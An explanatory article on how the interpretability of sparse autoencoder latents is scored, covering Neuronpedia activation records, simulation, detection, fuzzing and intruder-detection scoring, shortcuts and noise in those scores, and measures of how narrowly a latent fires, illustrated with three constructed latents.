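# Measuring the interpretability of sparse autoencoder latents from their strongest activating examples

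## Sparse autoencoders and the activation records published for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands or millions. Researchers call these units latents or features, and they train SAEs in the hope that each latent will stand for one thing a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a programming language. To check whether a latent does, a reader usually looks at the snippets of text on which it is most active. Public sites now offer such snippets for tens of millions of latents, far more than anyone can read. Three quantities are very easy to compute from the same data and might replace some of the reading: how narrowly a latent fires, how varied the tokens are on which it fires most strongly, and how often it fires.

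### Tokens, activations and latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Capital letters and leading spaces matter, so "river" and "River" are normally two different tokens. At each layer, the model's activation at a token is a vector **x**, a list of *d* numbers.

Interpreting **x** one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the activation space, which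 is a weighted mixture of neurons. This works reasonably well as long as only a few of the properties are present at any one token.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns **x** into a much longer vector **z**, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild **x** from **z**:

**z** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

The vector **z** has *m* entries, one for each latent, and *m* is usually much larger than *d*. The entry *z*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i* at this token. Column *i* of the matrix W_dec is the direction that latent *i* contributes to the rebuilt vector **x̂**, in proportion to *z*ᵢ. The two **b** terms are constant offsets. Because *m* exceeds *d*, many different **z** would rebuild the same **x** equally well. The problem is solvable only because **z** must also be sparse, with very few nonzero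 entries. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimize the squared error between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the size of the latent activations. They extracted 4,096 latents from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely, and up to 131,072 in the largest, using 8 billion recorded activations.

σ is the activation rule, which determines which latents are active. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive values unchanged. TopK keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, which directly fixes the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK and scaled up to an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

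A latent "fires" on a token when its value after the activation rule is above zero, so the choice of rule affects any statistic that counts firings. Suppose the encoder produces the values 3.1, 2.2, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4 for five latents at one token. ReLU leaves four active, TopK with *k* = 2 leaves two, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves three. Two SAEs trained on the same model can therefore differ in how often their latents fire for reasons unrelated to meaning.

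### What a published record contains

The largest public collection of such latents is probably Neuronpedia, a site that the engineer Johnny Lin created in 2023. Each latent has its own page and an identifier made up of the model, the source (layer, type of SAE and usually its size) and an index number. For example, gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232 is latent 4232 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the attention output at layer 3 of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

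The main part of a record is its list of top-activating examples. Each example is a short stretch of text from a corpus, stored as a list of tokens and an equally long list of the latent's activation values at those tokens. For a latent that responds to single words, most of the values are zero. The token with the highest value is the peak token, and the site ranks the examples by that value. The site shows each example as colored text, darker where the activation is stronger.

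Several summary fields accompany this core. For example, Neuronpedia's record for latent 77369 in one of the Llama Scope SAEs, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained on Llama-3.1-8B, gives the explanation "concepts related to entropy and information theory", the model that wrote it (GPT-4o-mini) and the prompting method. It also lists the output tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, among them " Shannon", " entropy", "Entropy", "entropy" and " Claude", and the ones it suppresses most. Three of those five are spellings of one word, so any measure that counts distinct tokens needs a rule for handling such variants.

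The page also gives the latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.027%. The dashboard is listed as using 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from the SlimPajama corpus, or 3,145,728 tokens in total. If the density refers to the same sample, the latent was active on about 850 of those tokens.

These samples differ between records. For a latent from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2, Neuronpedia built the dashboard from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, taken from a different corpus, an edition of the Pile. For a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers, it used 16,384 such prompts. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), the software that produces records in Neuronpedia's format, lets the person generating the data set the total number of prompts and a sparsity threshold. A latent's density and top examples therefore depend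 on the sample. For example, a latent for Korean legal terms would look nearly dead on a sample with no Korean.

The Gemma Scope record includes more configuration details than the Llama Scope one, among them the layer, the number of latents (16,384), the numerical precision and the context size. The SAE file name contains "average_l0_73", which means that an average of 73 latents are active at each token, less than half a percent of the total. The record lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU, so a user who reads only the activation function field would get the activation rule wrong.

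Of all the fields, the explanation needs the most caution. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site showed the top activations of many latents to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked for a description; visitors can vote on the result or add their own. Some explanations also have a score out of 100 for how well they predict where the latent fires. One latent, with a density of 0.003%, has three explanations on Neuronpedia. The first is "code snippets or database schemas", the second refers to SQL statements that select and aggregate data, and the third to numeric literals in schema definitions. These overlap, but the latent should fire more or less anywhere in the code if the first is right, and mainly on the numbers if the third is. A reader would need the activation value at each token to tell which is closer, and because the latent's page lists none, they would have to run the model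 on some code to get them.

Users can download all of this. The site serves every latent's record as JSON, and the Python library fetches a record by its identifier. For larger jobs, Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* points to bulk files for some of the SAEs. It doesn't list their field names, which may differ from the labels on the page, but anyone writing code to read an export can get the names from a downloaded file.

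### How the examples are cut, and what they allow one to compute

A stored example is usually only part of the prompt. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the examples that Neuronpedia keeps with its scoring runs for 500 randomly drawn latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Each example is a 17-token window cut around the peak, the token where the latent activates most strongly. In 91.3% of the windows where the latent is active, the peak is the ninth token. Newer scoring runs on the site, for Gemma-2-2B, use the full context.

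A model that writes explanations may receive a longer stretch of text. *np_max-act*, one of Neuronpedia's own explanation methods, gives the model 24 tokens around the token with the highest activation, plus that token by itself.

The fraction of positions on which a latent is active depends on the length of the window. A latent that fires on exactly one token is active on 1 of 17 positions (5.9%) in a 17-token window, but on 1 of 128 (0.8%) in a whole prompt of 128 tokens. Cropping loses more information about a latent that stays active through a whole paragraph, since a 17-token window can't show where the activity begins or ends. Latents can be compared fairly only if their windows have the same length.

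Large text corpora contain many duplicates, such as license notices, cookie warnings and navigation menus that recur word for word on thousands of pages. If a latent responds strongly to one phrase in a license notice, its ten strongest examples may be ten copies of the same text. The peak token will then be the same in all ten, and the latent will look like a detector for a single word even if it responds to a wide range of legal language elsewhere. Removing exact copies helps, but catching notices that differ only in the year or company name would require a looser test of similarity.

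Once the windows are cleaned, one can compute several statistics from them without loading the language model or the SAE. The peak token of each example and its value show how often the most common peak token recurs and by how much the strongest example exceeds the second. One can also count the active positions in each window and list every token in the windows on which the latent fires. Firing frequency needs no computation because the density is a stored field, but nobody can check it from the examples.

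Other quantities require a fresh run of the model. One is the full distribution of tokens on which a latent fires, since the stored windows hold only the strongest activity, which may not resemble the rest. Others are the latent's behavior on text written to test a hypothesis and how switching the latent off changes the model's output. Even repeating a published measurement takes some care. Chen could reproduce the public activation values only after placing the special beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. The first position of a sequence tends to have extreme internal values, and an SAE trained with a special token there will respond to an ordinary word in that position as if it were the outlier.

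### Why cheap measures are attractive

Lin (2025) reported in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that, as of March 2025, the site held more than 60 million latents, features and concepts from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Spending one minute on each of the 60 million, day and night, would take a person about 114 years. The site continues to add more, and its current home page lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, among others.

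Language models read examples faster than people do, but using them still takes computation. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that each new SAE requires running the language model over a corpus again, computing the activations, retrieving the examples and asking another model to summarize each latent separately. Scoring the summaries requires further model calls. By comparison, a laptop can count the tokens in ten stored windows in a fraction of a second.

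Training an SAE doesn't produce a measure of how interpretable its latents are. The reconstruction error measures how closely **x̂** matches **x**, and a set of latents could rebuild the activations very well while meaning nothing to a reader. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for an easily measured number that would indicate whether the method is working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find one that satisfied them.

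A proxy for interpretability could be useful without being very accurate. Just moving the uninterpretable latents to the bottom of the reading list would save most of the work. But a proxy that systematically ranked one kind of meaningful latent too low, such as latents for broad topics, could be worse than having none.

No published work seems to compute all three measures together from such records and compare them with interpretability, and no standard definition exists. The closest is *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that write fluent text to activate a chosen latent. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues suspected that some latents would be harder to activate than others, so they picked 205 latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope by hand and sorted them along three axes. Activation density is the proportion of tokens that activate the latent. Vocabulary diversity ranges from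 latents that fire on a single word to those that fire on many related concepts. Locality separates latents that fire sharply on single tokens from those whose activity spreads over a paragraph, such as one that detects French. Each axis has a low, a medium and a high level, and the researchers found at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations.

Every combination of the three properties occurs, so none of them follows from the other two. Graham and colleagues looked for interesting examples of each combination, so their examples are weak evidence of how common each one is. They also describe diversity and locality only in words. Computing these for a million latents requires deciding whether "river" and "River" are one word or two, and whether a sharp latent is one that fires on few positions or one whose strongest value is much larger than the next. Reasonable people could choose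 differently, and the choice can change which latents look narrow.

### Three constructed latents

A small invented data set makes such choices easier to follow. The three latents below do not come from a real SAE. Each has ten top-activating examples, and each example is a window of 17 tokens.

| Constructed latent | Peak tokens in the ten windows | Two highest activation values | Active tokens per window | Density | Clear meaning? |
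|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "river" nine times, "River" once | 10.0 and 9.8 | 1 | 0.002% | Yes: the word "river" |
| B | ten different words, all in court reports | 12.0 and 8.0 | 6 | 0.3% | Yes: court reports |
| C | "cat" five times, a semicolon five times | 10.0 and 9.8 | 1 | 0.002% | No |

Latent A is a single-token latent, meaning it responds to one vocabulary item and its variants. A person would recognize this after two or three examples. Latent B takes longer because no word repeats at the peak. The reader has to notice that all ten snippets come from the same kind of text, though the pattern is clear once noticed. Latent C is polysemantic. It responds to both cats and semicolons, and a short description can cover both only by listing them.

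A and C have the same entries for density, active tokens and the two highest values, so any measure built from those three columns alone gives them the same result, although one has a clear meaning and the other has none. They differ only in which tokens are at their peaks.

The densities also determine what share of each latent's firings the ten windows contain. In a sample of 3.1 million tokens, the size of Llama Scope's, A and C would each fire about 63 times, and the windows for each would contain 10 of those firings. B would fire about 9,400 times, and its windows would contain 60, well under one percent.

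## What counts as an interpretable latent, and how it is scored

Latents A and B have a clear meaning by stipulation. For a real latent, someone has to decide whether the meaning is clear, and researchers use at least three standards. The first counts a latent as interpretable if a person who reads its examples finds a clear pattern in them. The second requires that someone can write a description that predicts where the latent activates. The third requires only that a judge, either a person or a language model, can tell text that activates the latent from text that doesn't, even if the judge couldn't put the difference into words.

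A latent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Most readers would deny that latent C has a clear meaning, yet the description "the word 'cat' or a semicolon" might predict its activity quite well. Conversely, readers might immediately recognize new examples of a latent for a certain tone of writing but fail to describe them. A quick measure may therefore be a good proxy under one standard and a poor one under another. How good it looks will also depend on how accurately the standard can be measured.

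### Human ratings

The most direct method is to have people inspect a random sample of latents. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs trained on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They inspected 30 randomly chosen live latents from each SAE. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, they judged an average of 80% interpretable, ranging from 60% at layer 8 to 97% at layers 0, 2 and 4. At the one layer of Gemma-2B they examined, they judged 66% interpretable.

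For a sample of 30, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between layers could be chance. Kissane and colleagues warn that their sample is small and that human judgment may be flawed. Besides the strongest examples, their dashboards included examples from randomly chosen ranges of activation, the output tokens that the latent promotes, and the earlier tokens that contributed to its value. Some of these latents might have looked obscure to a reader who saw only the ten strongest examples.

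One can check a rater's verdict, though it takes work. One latent in a two-layer model seemed to fire on a repeated token if "board" had followed its first occurrence, such as the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. Kissane and colleagues wrote a rule to detect this pattern and compared it with the latent's activity. Nearly all of the stronger activations fit the pattern, but some of the weakest did not.

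### Scoring a written explanation

Automated scoring usually needs two models. The explainer, a language model, writes a description of the latent, and the judge uses that description to predict something about the latent's activity on other text. The explanation score measures how well the judge predicts it.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons, the judge predicts an activation value for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true values *a* and the predicted values *p*, over all tokens of all examples together:

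*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

Here *ā* and *p̄* are the averages. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 on the five tokens of "the river was very wide", and the judge predicts 0, 8, 0, 0, 2. The score is 0.97. Doubling all the predictions wouldn't change the score, since correlation doesn't depend on scale, but moving the 8 from "river" to "wide" would make it negative. The examples are normally a mix of the latent's strongest ones and random text.

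Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that simulation puts the effort in the wrong place. Because a latent is silent on almost all text, most of the variation in its values comes from whether it fires, and much less from how strongly. They therefore prefer two tests with yes-or-no answers:

- **Detection.** The judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. It doesn't have to find the token.
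- **Fuzzing.** The judge reads a passage in which some tokens carry marks, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the description refers to.

A common way to score the judge's answers is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a latent might fire on "the" only in legal text but have the explanation "the word 'the'". The explanation does very well in fuzzing because the marks fall on "the" in the activating passages and mostly on other words elsewhere. It does badly in detection because nearly every English passage contains "the", so the judge would accept all of those passages. Neither test reliably reveals a latent that fails to fire on text its explanation covers, because randomly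 drawn negatives rarely include such text.

Cost is the other reason for moving away from simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the judge fills in all the values in one pass and $18,700 if it goes token by token. The one-pass method requires probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't expose. At these prices, scoring the 60 million entries that Neuronpedia held in March 2025 would cost about $350,000 by detection and $11 million by token-by-token simulation.

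To see whether these scores track human opinion, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well the explanations of 81 latents fit particular passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Because people rated the explanations and not the latents themselves, a low rating doesn't show whether the latent is obscure or the explainer described a clear latent badly.

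The most widely used benchmark in this area, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), also uses detection to measure interpretability. A language model describes a latent from a range of activating examples, then predicts which passages in a test set activate it, and the score is its accuracy. An SAE's interpretability score is the average over its latents, all weighted equally regardless of how often they fire. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 SAEs on this and seven other measures. The others cover different properties, such as how much of the performance of the model the SAE was trained on remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, or whether removing a few latents removes one concept without affecting others. Karvonen and colleagues report that automated interpretability scores of this kind often distinguish poorly between SAE designs.

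### Scoring without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, score latents without written descriptions. They call a latent interpretable if a human can distinguish its activating examples from non-activating ones. They object that the usual approach, which relies on written descriptions, assumes every meaningful latent can be described briefly. That approach also adds choices, such as how many examples to show the explainer and how to phrase the prompt.

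In their main method, intruder detection, a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the judge has to pick the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The active tokens are marked in the four real examples, and the intruder has about the average number of marks, placed on random tokens. In each trial, the four real examples all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the final score averages over all ten tenths.

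Paulo and Belrose performed the task themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the top tenth. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The latents' scores with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, although the human scores tended to be higher. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest judge they tried, scored 27%.

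The human scores are fairly rough, since each is based on 10 to 20 attempts. For a latent with 15 attempts and 64% correct, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The scores are also limited because the two people who designed the task were its only human judges.

A decent score doesn't guarantee a single meaning either. Take a latent like C that fires equally often on cats and on semicolons, and suppose an ideal judge sees only which tokens are marked. In one of eight trials, all four real examples are of the same kind, and in three of eight, there are two of each kind. In both cases the intruder is the only passage that matches no other, so the judge can identify it. In the remaining half of the trials, the split is three to one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the unmatched real example. The expected accuracy is 75%, above the human average for real latents.

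In a variant of the task, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, a judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. When four passages came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51% of the time. So for many latents, the passages that activate them most strongly differ visibly from those that activate them most weakly.

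The second method, example embedding, needs no large language model as a judge. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, such that similar passages get similar vectors. One activating passage, the query *q*, is then compared with a set of other activating passages *e*⁺ and a set of non-activating ones *e*⁻:

Δ = average of cos(*q*, *e*⁺) − average of cos(*q*, *e*⁻)

The cosine is close to 1 for vectors that point the same way. If the activating passages resemble one another, Δ will be positive. Paulo and Belrose calculate the equivalent for a non-activating query. They summarize many such comparisons as an AUROC, which is 0.5 when the two classes can't be told apart and 1 when the separation is perfect.

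With an off-the-shelf embedding model, the correlation with human intruder detection was only 0.42. Paulo and Belrose suspect that such models don't capture what the marks around the active tokens mean. They fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter model on about 300 latents from another SAE-like network, which raised the correlation to 0.78. They conclude that this method agrees less with humans than the language-model judge does, but their table shows it agreeing slightly more.

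| Method | Needs an explanation? | Correlation with human ratings of explanations (Paulo and colleagues, 81 latents) | Correlation with human intruder detection (Paulo and Belrose, 105 latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | Yes | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | – | 0.75 |
| Example embedding, fine-tuned | No | – | 0.78 |

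Fuzzing predicts the human intruder scores about as well as the two methods designed to avoid explanations. One of those two, the embedding method, isn't entirely independent of explanations, because Paulo and Belrose chose latents with high fuzzing and detection scores for fine-tuning. Detection, which SAEBench uses, predicts the human scores clearly less well than the other three methods.

### Shortcuts in the scoring data

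A high explanation score is evidence about a latent only if the judge needed the explanation to achieve that score. Chen tested this on Neuronpedia's 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for the 500 GPT-2 small latents mentioned earlier, using a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token of the window is marked. The rule uses neither the explanation nor the text, but it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same items.

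The cause is how the pipeline builds the items. In activating windows, it marks the tokens where the latent is strongly active. Most of these windows have the peak in the middle, so the middle token is nearly always marked. Non-activating windows have no activity to mark, so the pipeline picks positions with a random number generator. The generator restarts from the same seed each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the middle. Non-activating windows also have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9, and a second rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

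The middle-token rule's score is uncertain because Neuronpedia's stored runs don't record which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on the non-activating windows were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the judges. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions, so it is safer evidence that the items reveal their answers. Chen found a similar problem in newer Gemma-2-2B runs that don't center the windows. Counting marks scored 0.981 there, compared with 0.794 for the judges, but this covers only 12 latents.

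This doesn't prove that the judges used the shortcut. For each judge that Chen examined, the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 items, and the judges usually got these right. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on latents where counting marks worked well, perhaps because they noticed the number of marks, or perhaps just because some latents are easier by any method.

For simulation, Chen also built data without the position cue, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text for 49 of the latents, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Predicting the same position for every latent scored at most 0.015, whichever position was used. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers, scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. So these two judges do get information from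 the explanations. The same experiment has not been done for fuzzing; Chen worked out how to place the marks but did not build the items.

Jev scored 0.478 on the original centered snippets, and its score was higher on them than on the new windows for 44 of the 49 latents. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of random text, so the cropping may explain only part of the drop. The order of the latents was fairly similar in both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

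If a study uses centered windows to test whether narrow latents are more interpretable, it could find a strong relationship between narrowness and simulation scores that comes largely from the cropping. For example, two latents, A and B, might have equally clear meanings and 20 activating windows and 5 silent ones each, all 17 tokens long, with the same value at every active token. A "simulation" that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others contains no information about either latent. It scores 0.89 for A, which is active only at the peak, and 0.29 for B, which is active on six tokens per window. The same prediction averages 0.732 on the real snippets of the 500 latents.

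### How much the settings move a score

Even without shortcuts, a latent's score may change when someone runs the same test again. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly and changed one setting at a time: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. They summarize stability with the intraclass correlation:

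ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent across runs)

It is near 1 if each latent keeps its score from run to run, and near 0 if the differences between latents are no larger than the noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The values for Pythia-160M were:

| What changes between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
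| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent for programming syntax would rarely activate on Wikipedia text. That explanation doesn't apply to the variation between random draws. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Almost none of this variation is visible in the averages. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora.

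Noise in the scores limits how well any low-compute proxy for interpretability can appear to do. If a score is the latent's true interpretability plus random noise, no proxy can correlate with it by more than the square root of the score's reliability. Detection scores have an ICC of 0.18 between draws, so even a proxy that tracked interpretability perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with the scores from a single run. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be quite impressive.

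The noise is probably not this bad everywhere. In Paulo and Belrose's study, which used 100 prompts per latent, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder detection, which would be unlikely if its reliability there were below 0.59. The corpora of van der Ben and colleagues had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each, or 320,000 tokens, in which a latent as rare as A would fire about six times. Requiring at least ten activating examples would have removed half of the Apertus latents. Averaging over more examples would presumably help a lot, but I know of no measurement that shows how many are enough.

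The same instability affects comparisons between SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues found that SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores. That maximum was for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. They used a single judge model and one layer per language model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other setups.

### Interpretability and usefulness

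A latent that passes all these tests may still not be very useful. The scores are based on the text that activates a latent, and SAEs trained on the activity of random, untrained models can also score well. Steering is one practical use of latents. A researcher adds a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to push the text toward a topic such as cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability with SAEBench. To score steering, they had a language model rate the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that contained the concept but ignored the instruction scored 0.

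The rank correlation between interpretability and steering, Kendall's τ, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a randomly chosen pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token. At 520 or more active latents per token, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, the overall correlation fell to about zero.

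These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how well an individual latent's interpretability predicts its effect. Paulo and colleagues looked at individual latents and found a slight negative relationship between a latent's fuzzing score and how recognizable its effect on the output was. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Someone reading its top examples might well dismiss it as meaningless.

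## How narrowly a latent fires

"Narrow" can describe two different properties of a latent. A latent is positionally narrow if it is active on few of the tokens in a text, and lexically narrow if it is active on few items of the vocabulary. The explainer prompt in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two when it distinguishes token-level units, which respond to a few specific words or very short phrases, from concept-level ones, which are active on most or all words in a certain kind of sentence. Latents A and B fit this division well enough, but other latents would not. A latent that fires only on the first word of each quotation would be positionally narrow and lexically broad, and one that fires on every zero in a table full of zeros would be positionally broad and lexically narrow.

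### Counting active positions

Take a window of *L* tokens in which the latent has the activation values *a*₁ to *a*_L, with *a*_max at the peak. The share of active positions is

*s*(θ) = (number of positions where *a*ₜ > θ · *a*_max) / *L*

averaged over the latent's windows. The cut-off θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, every token on which the latent fires counts, so the result depends on the activation rule. A higher cut-off mostly removes this problem by ignoring faint values. However, there is no natural place to put it.

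Researchers also choose a threshold when they mark the active tokens in an example for a language model to read, and their choices vary widely. The labeling method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) marks every token with an activation above 0. SAEBench, as Wang and colleagues describe it, marks tokens above 1% of the highest value in the latent's strongest windows. A 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI suggests an optional cut-off at some fraction of each example's maximum, which helps the explainer with latents that fire densely. One of the group's experiments used 70%. An example in the documentation for the group's Delphi library (*Automated Interpretability*, on PyPI) uses a threshold of 0.3, presumably also as a fraction of the example's maximum. Meng and colleagues mark tokens that reach at least 60% of the example's maximum.

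Suppose that latent B has the values 12.0, 7.4, 5.0, 3.9, 1.5 and 0.1 on the six active tokens of its strongest window, and zero on the other eleven. The conventions then give the following results:

| Cut-off | Where it comes from | Active tokens of B | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | 6 | 35% |
| 1% of the maximum | SAEBench | 5 | 29% |
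| 30% | Delphi documentation | 4 | 24% |
| 60% | Meng and colleagues | 2 | 12% |
| 70% | EleutherAI | 1 | 6% |

Latent A has a share of 6% in every row, so B looks exactly as narrow as A at the highest cut-off. These choices were meant to show an explainer which tokens matter, so none of them is a mistake. But a figure for positional narrowness means little without its cut-off, and is probably worth computing at two cut-offs.

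The 17-token window is another limit, since it doesn't show how far a longer stretch of activity extends. One can at least detect possible cutoffs, because a latent that is active on the first or last token of the window may well stay active outside it.

Longer windows help only up to a point. SAEBench uses 21 tokens, Meng and colleagues up to 37, and Paulo and colleagues 32. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on latents that are active over longer stretches, because with longer examples they would have to show fewer of them or use a stronger explainer. Explanation scores are therefore likely to be too low for these broad latents, which adds to the advantage that centered windows already give narrow latents in simulation.

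### Counting vocabulary items

For lexical narrowness, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, define two measures on the *k* tokens that activate a latent most. The gap ratio compares the two highest activation values, *v*₁ and *v*₂:

gap ratio = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / *v*₁

Lexical purity is the share of the *k* slots that the most common token fills, after merging variants such as "river" and "River":

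purity = (slots filled by the most common token) / *k*

A third measure, the top-*m* activation share, sums a latent's activation separately for each token and divides the activation of the *m* tokens with the largest sums by the total. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses *m* = 30. With only ten peak tokens, *m* = 30 would give every latent a share of 1, so the table below uses 1 and 2. Its shares are based on the assumptions that the peaks of A and of C are all about equal and that the eight weaker peaks of B average 7.5.

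| Measure | A ("river") | B (court reports) | C (cats and semicolons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active positions, cut-off 0 | 6% | 35% | 6% |
| Gap ratio | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Purity, exact tokens | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Purity, case merged | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Top-1 activation share, case merged | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Top-2 activation share, case merged | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Purity and the top-1 share rank the latents sensibly, with A first, C second and B last. The top-2 share can't separate A from C because each of C's two meanings is a single token. The gap ratio puts B first. If a latent needs a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6 to count as single-token, A fails the gap condition, B fails the purity condition and C fails both. So none of the three qualifies, even though A is about as clear a single-token latent as one could construct.

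This happens because the gap ratio doesn't depend on which tokens the two values belong to. For A, both belong to "river". A latent that responds to a word regardless of context has nearly the same value every time the word occurs, so a more purely lexical latent has a smaller gap ratio. A large gap ratio shows only that one example stands out. For B, that example is a single court report, which doesn't show how wide a range of words B fires on.

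The gap ratio makes more sense if each slot holds a distinct vocabulary item with its highest activation, because it then measures how far the activation for "river" exceeds the next-highest word's. But a high purity is then very hard to reach, since a purity of 0.6 over 20 slots requires twelve variants of the same word.

One could instead keep the list of examples and compare the strongest token with the strongest *different* token. This leaves B at 0.33 and C at 0.02. For A, the ten windows contain no other word. If the weakest of the ten peaks is 9.5, we know only that no other word in the sample exceeded it, so the corrected gap ratio could be anywhere between 0.05 and 1. Finding the true value requires running the model.

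*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) directly tested how narrowly latents fire by passing single tokens through GPT-2 small and recording which latents responded. At layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token on its own. Predictions from these runs matched the top token for 39% of those latents and at least one token for 66%. In larger SAEs, fewer tokens triggered each latent.

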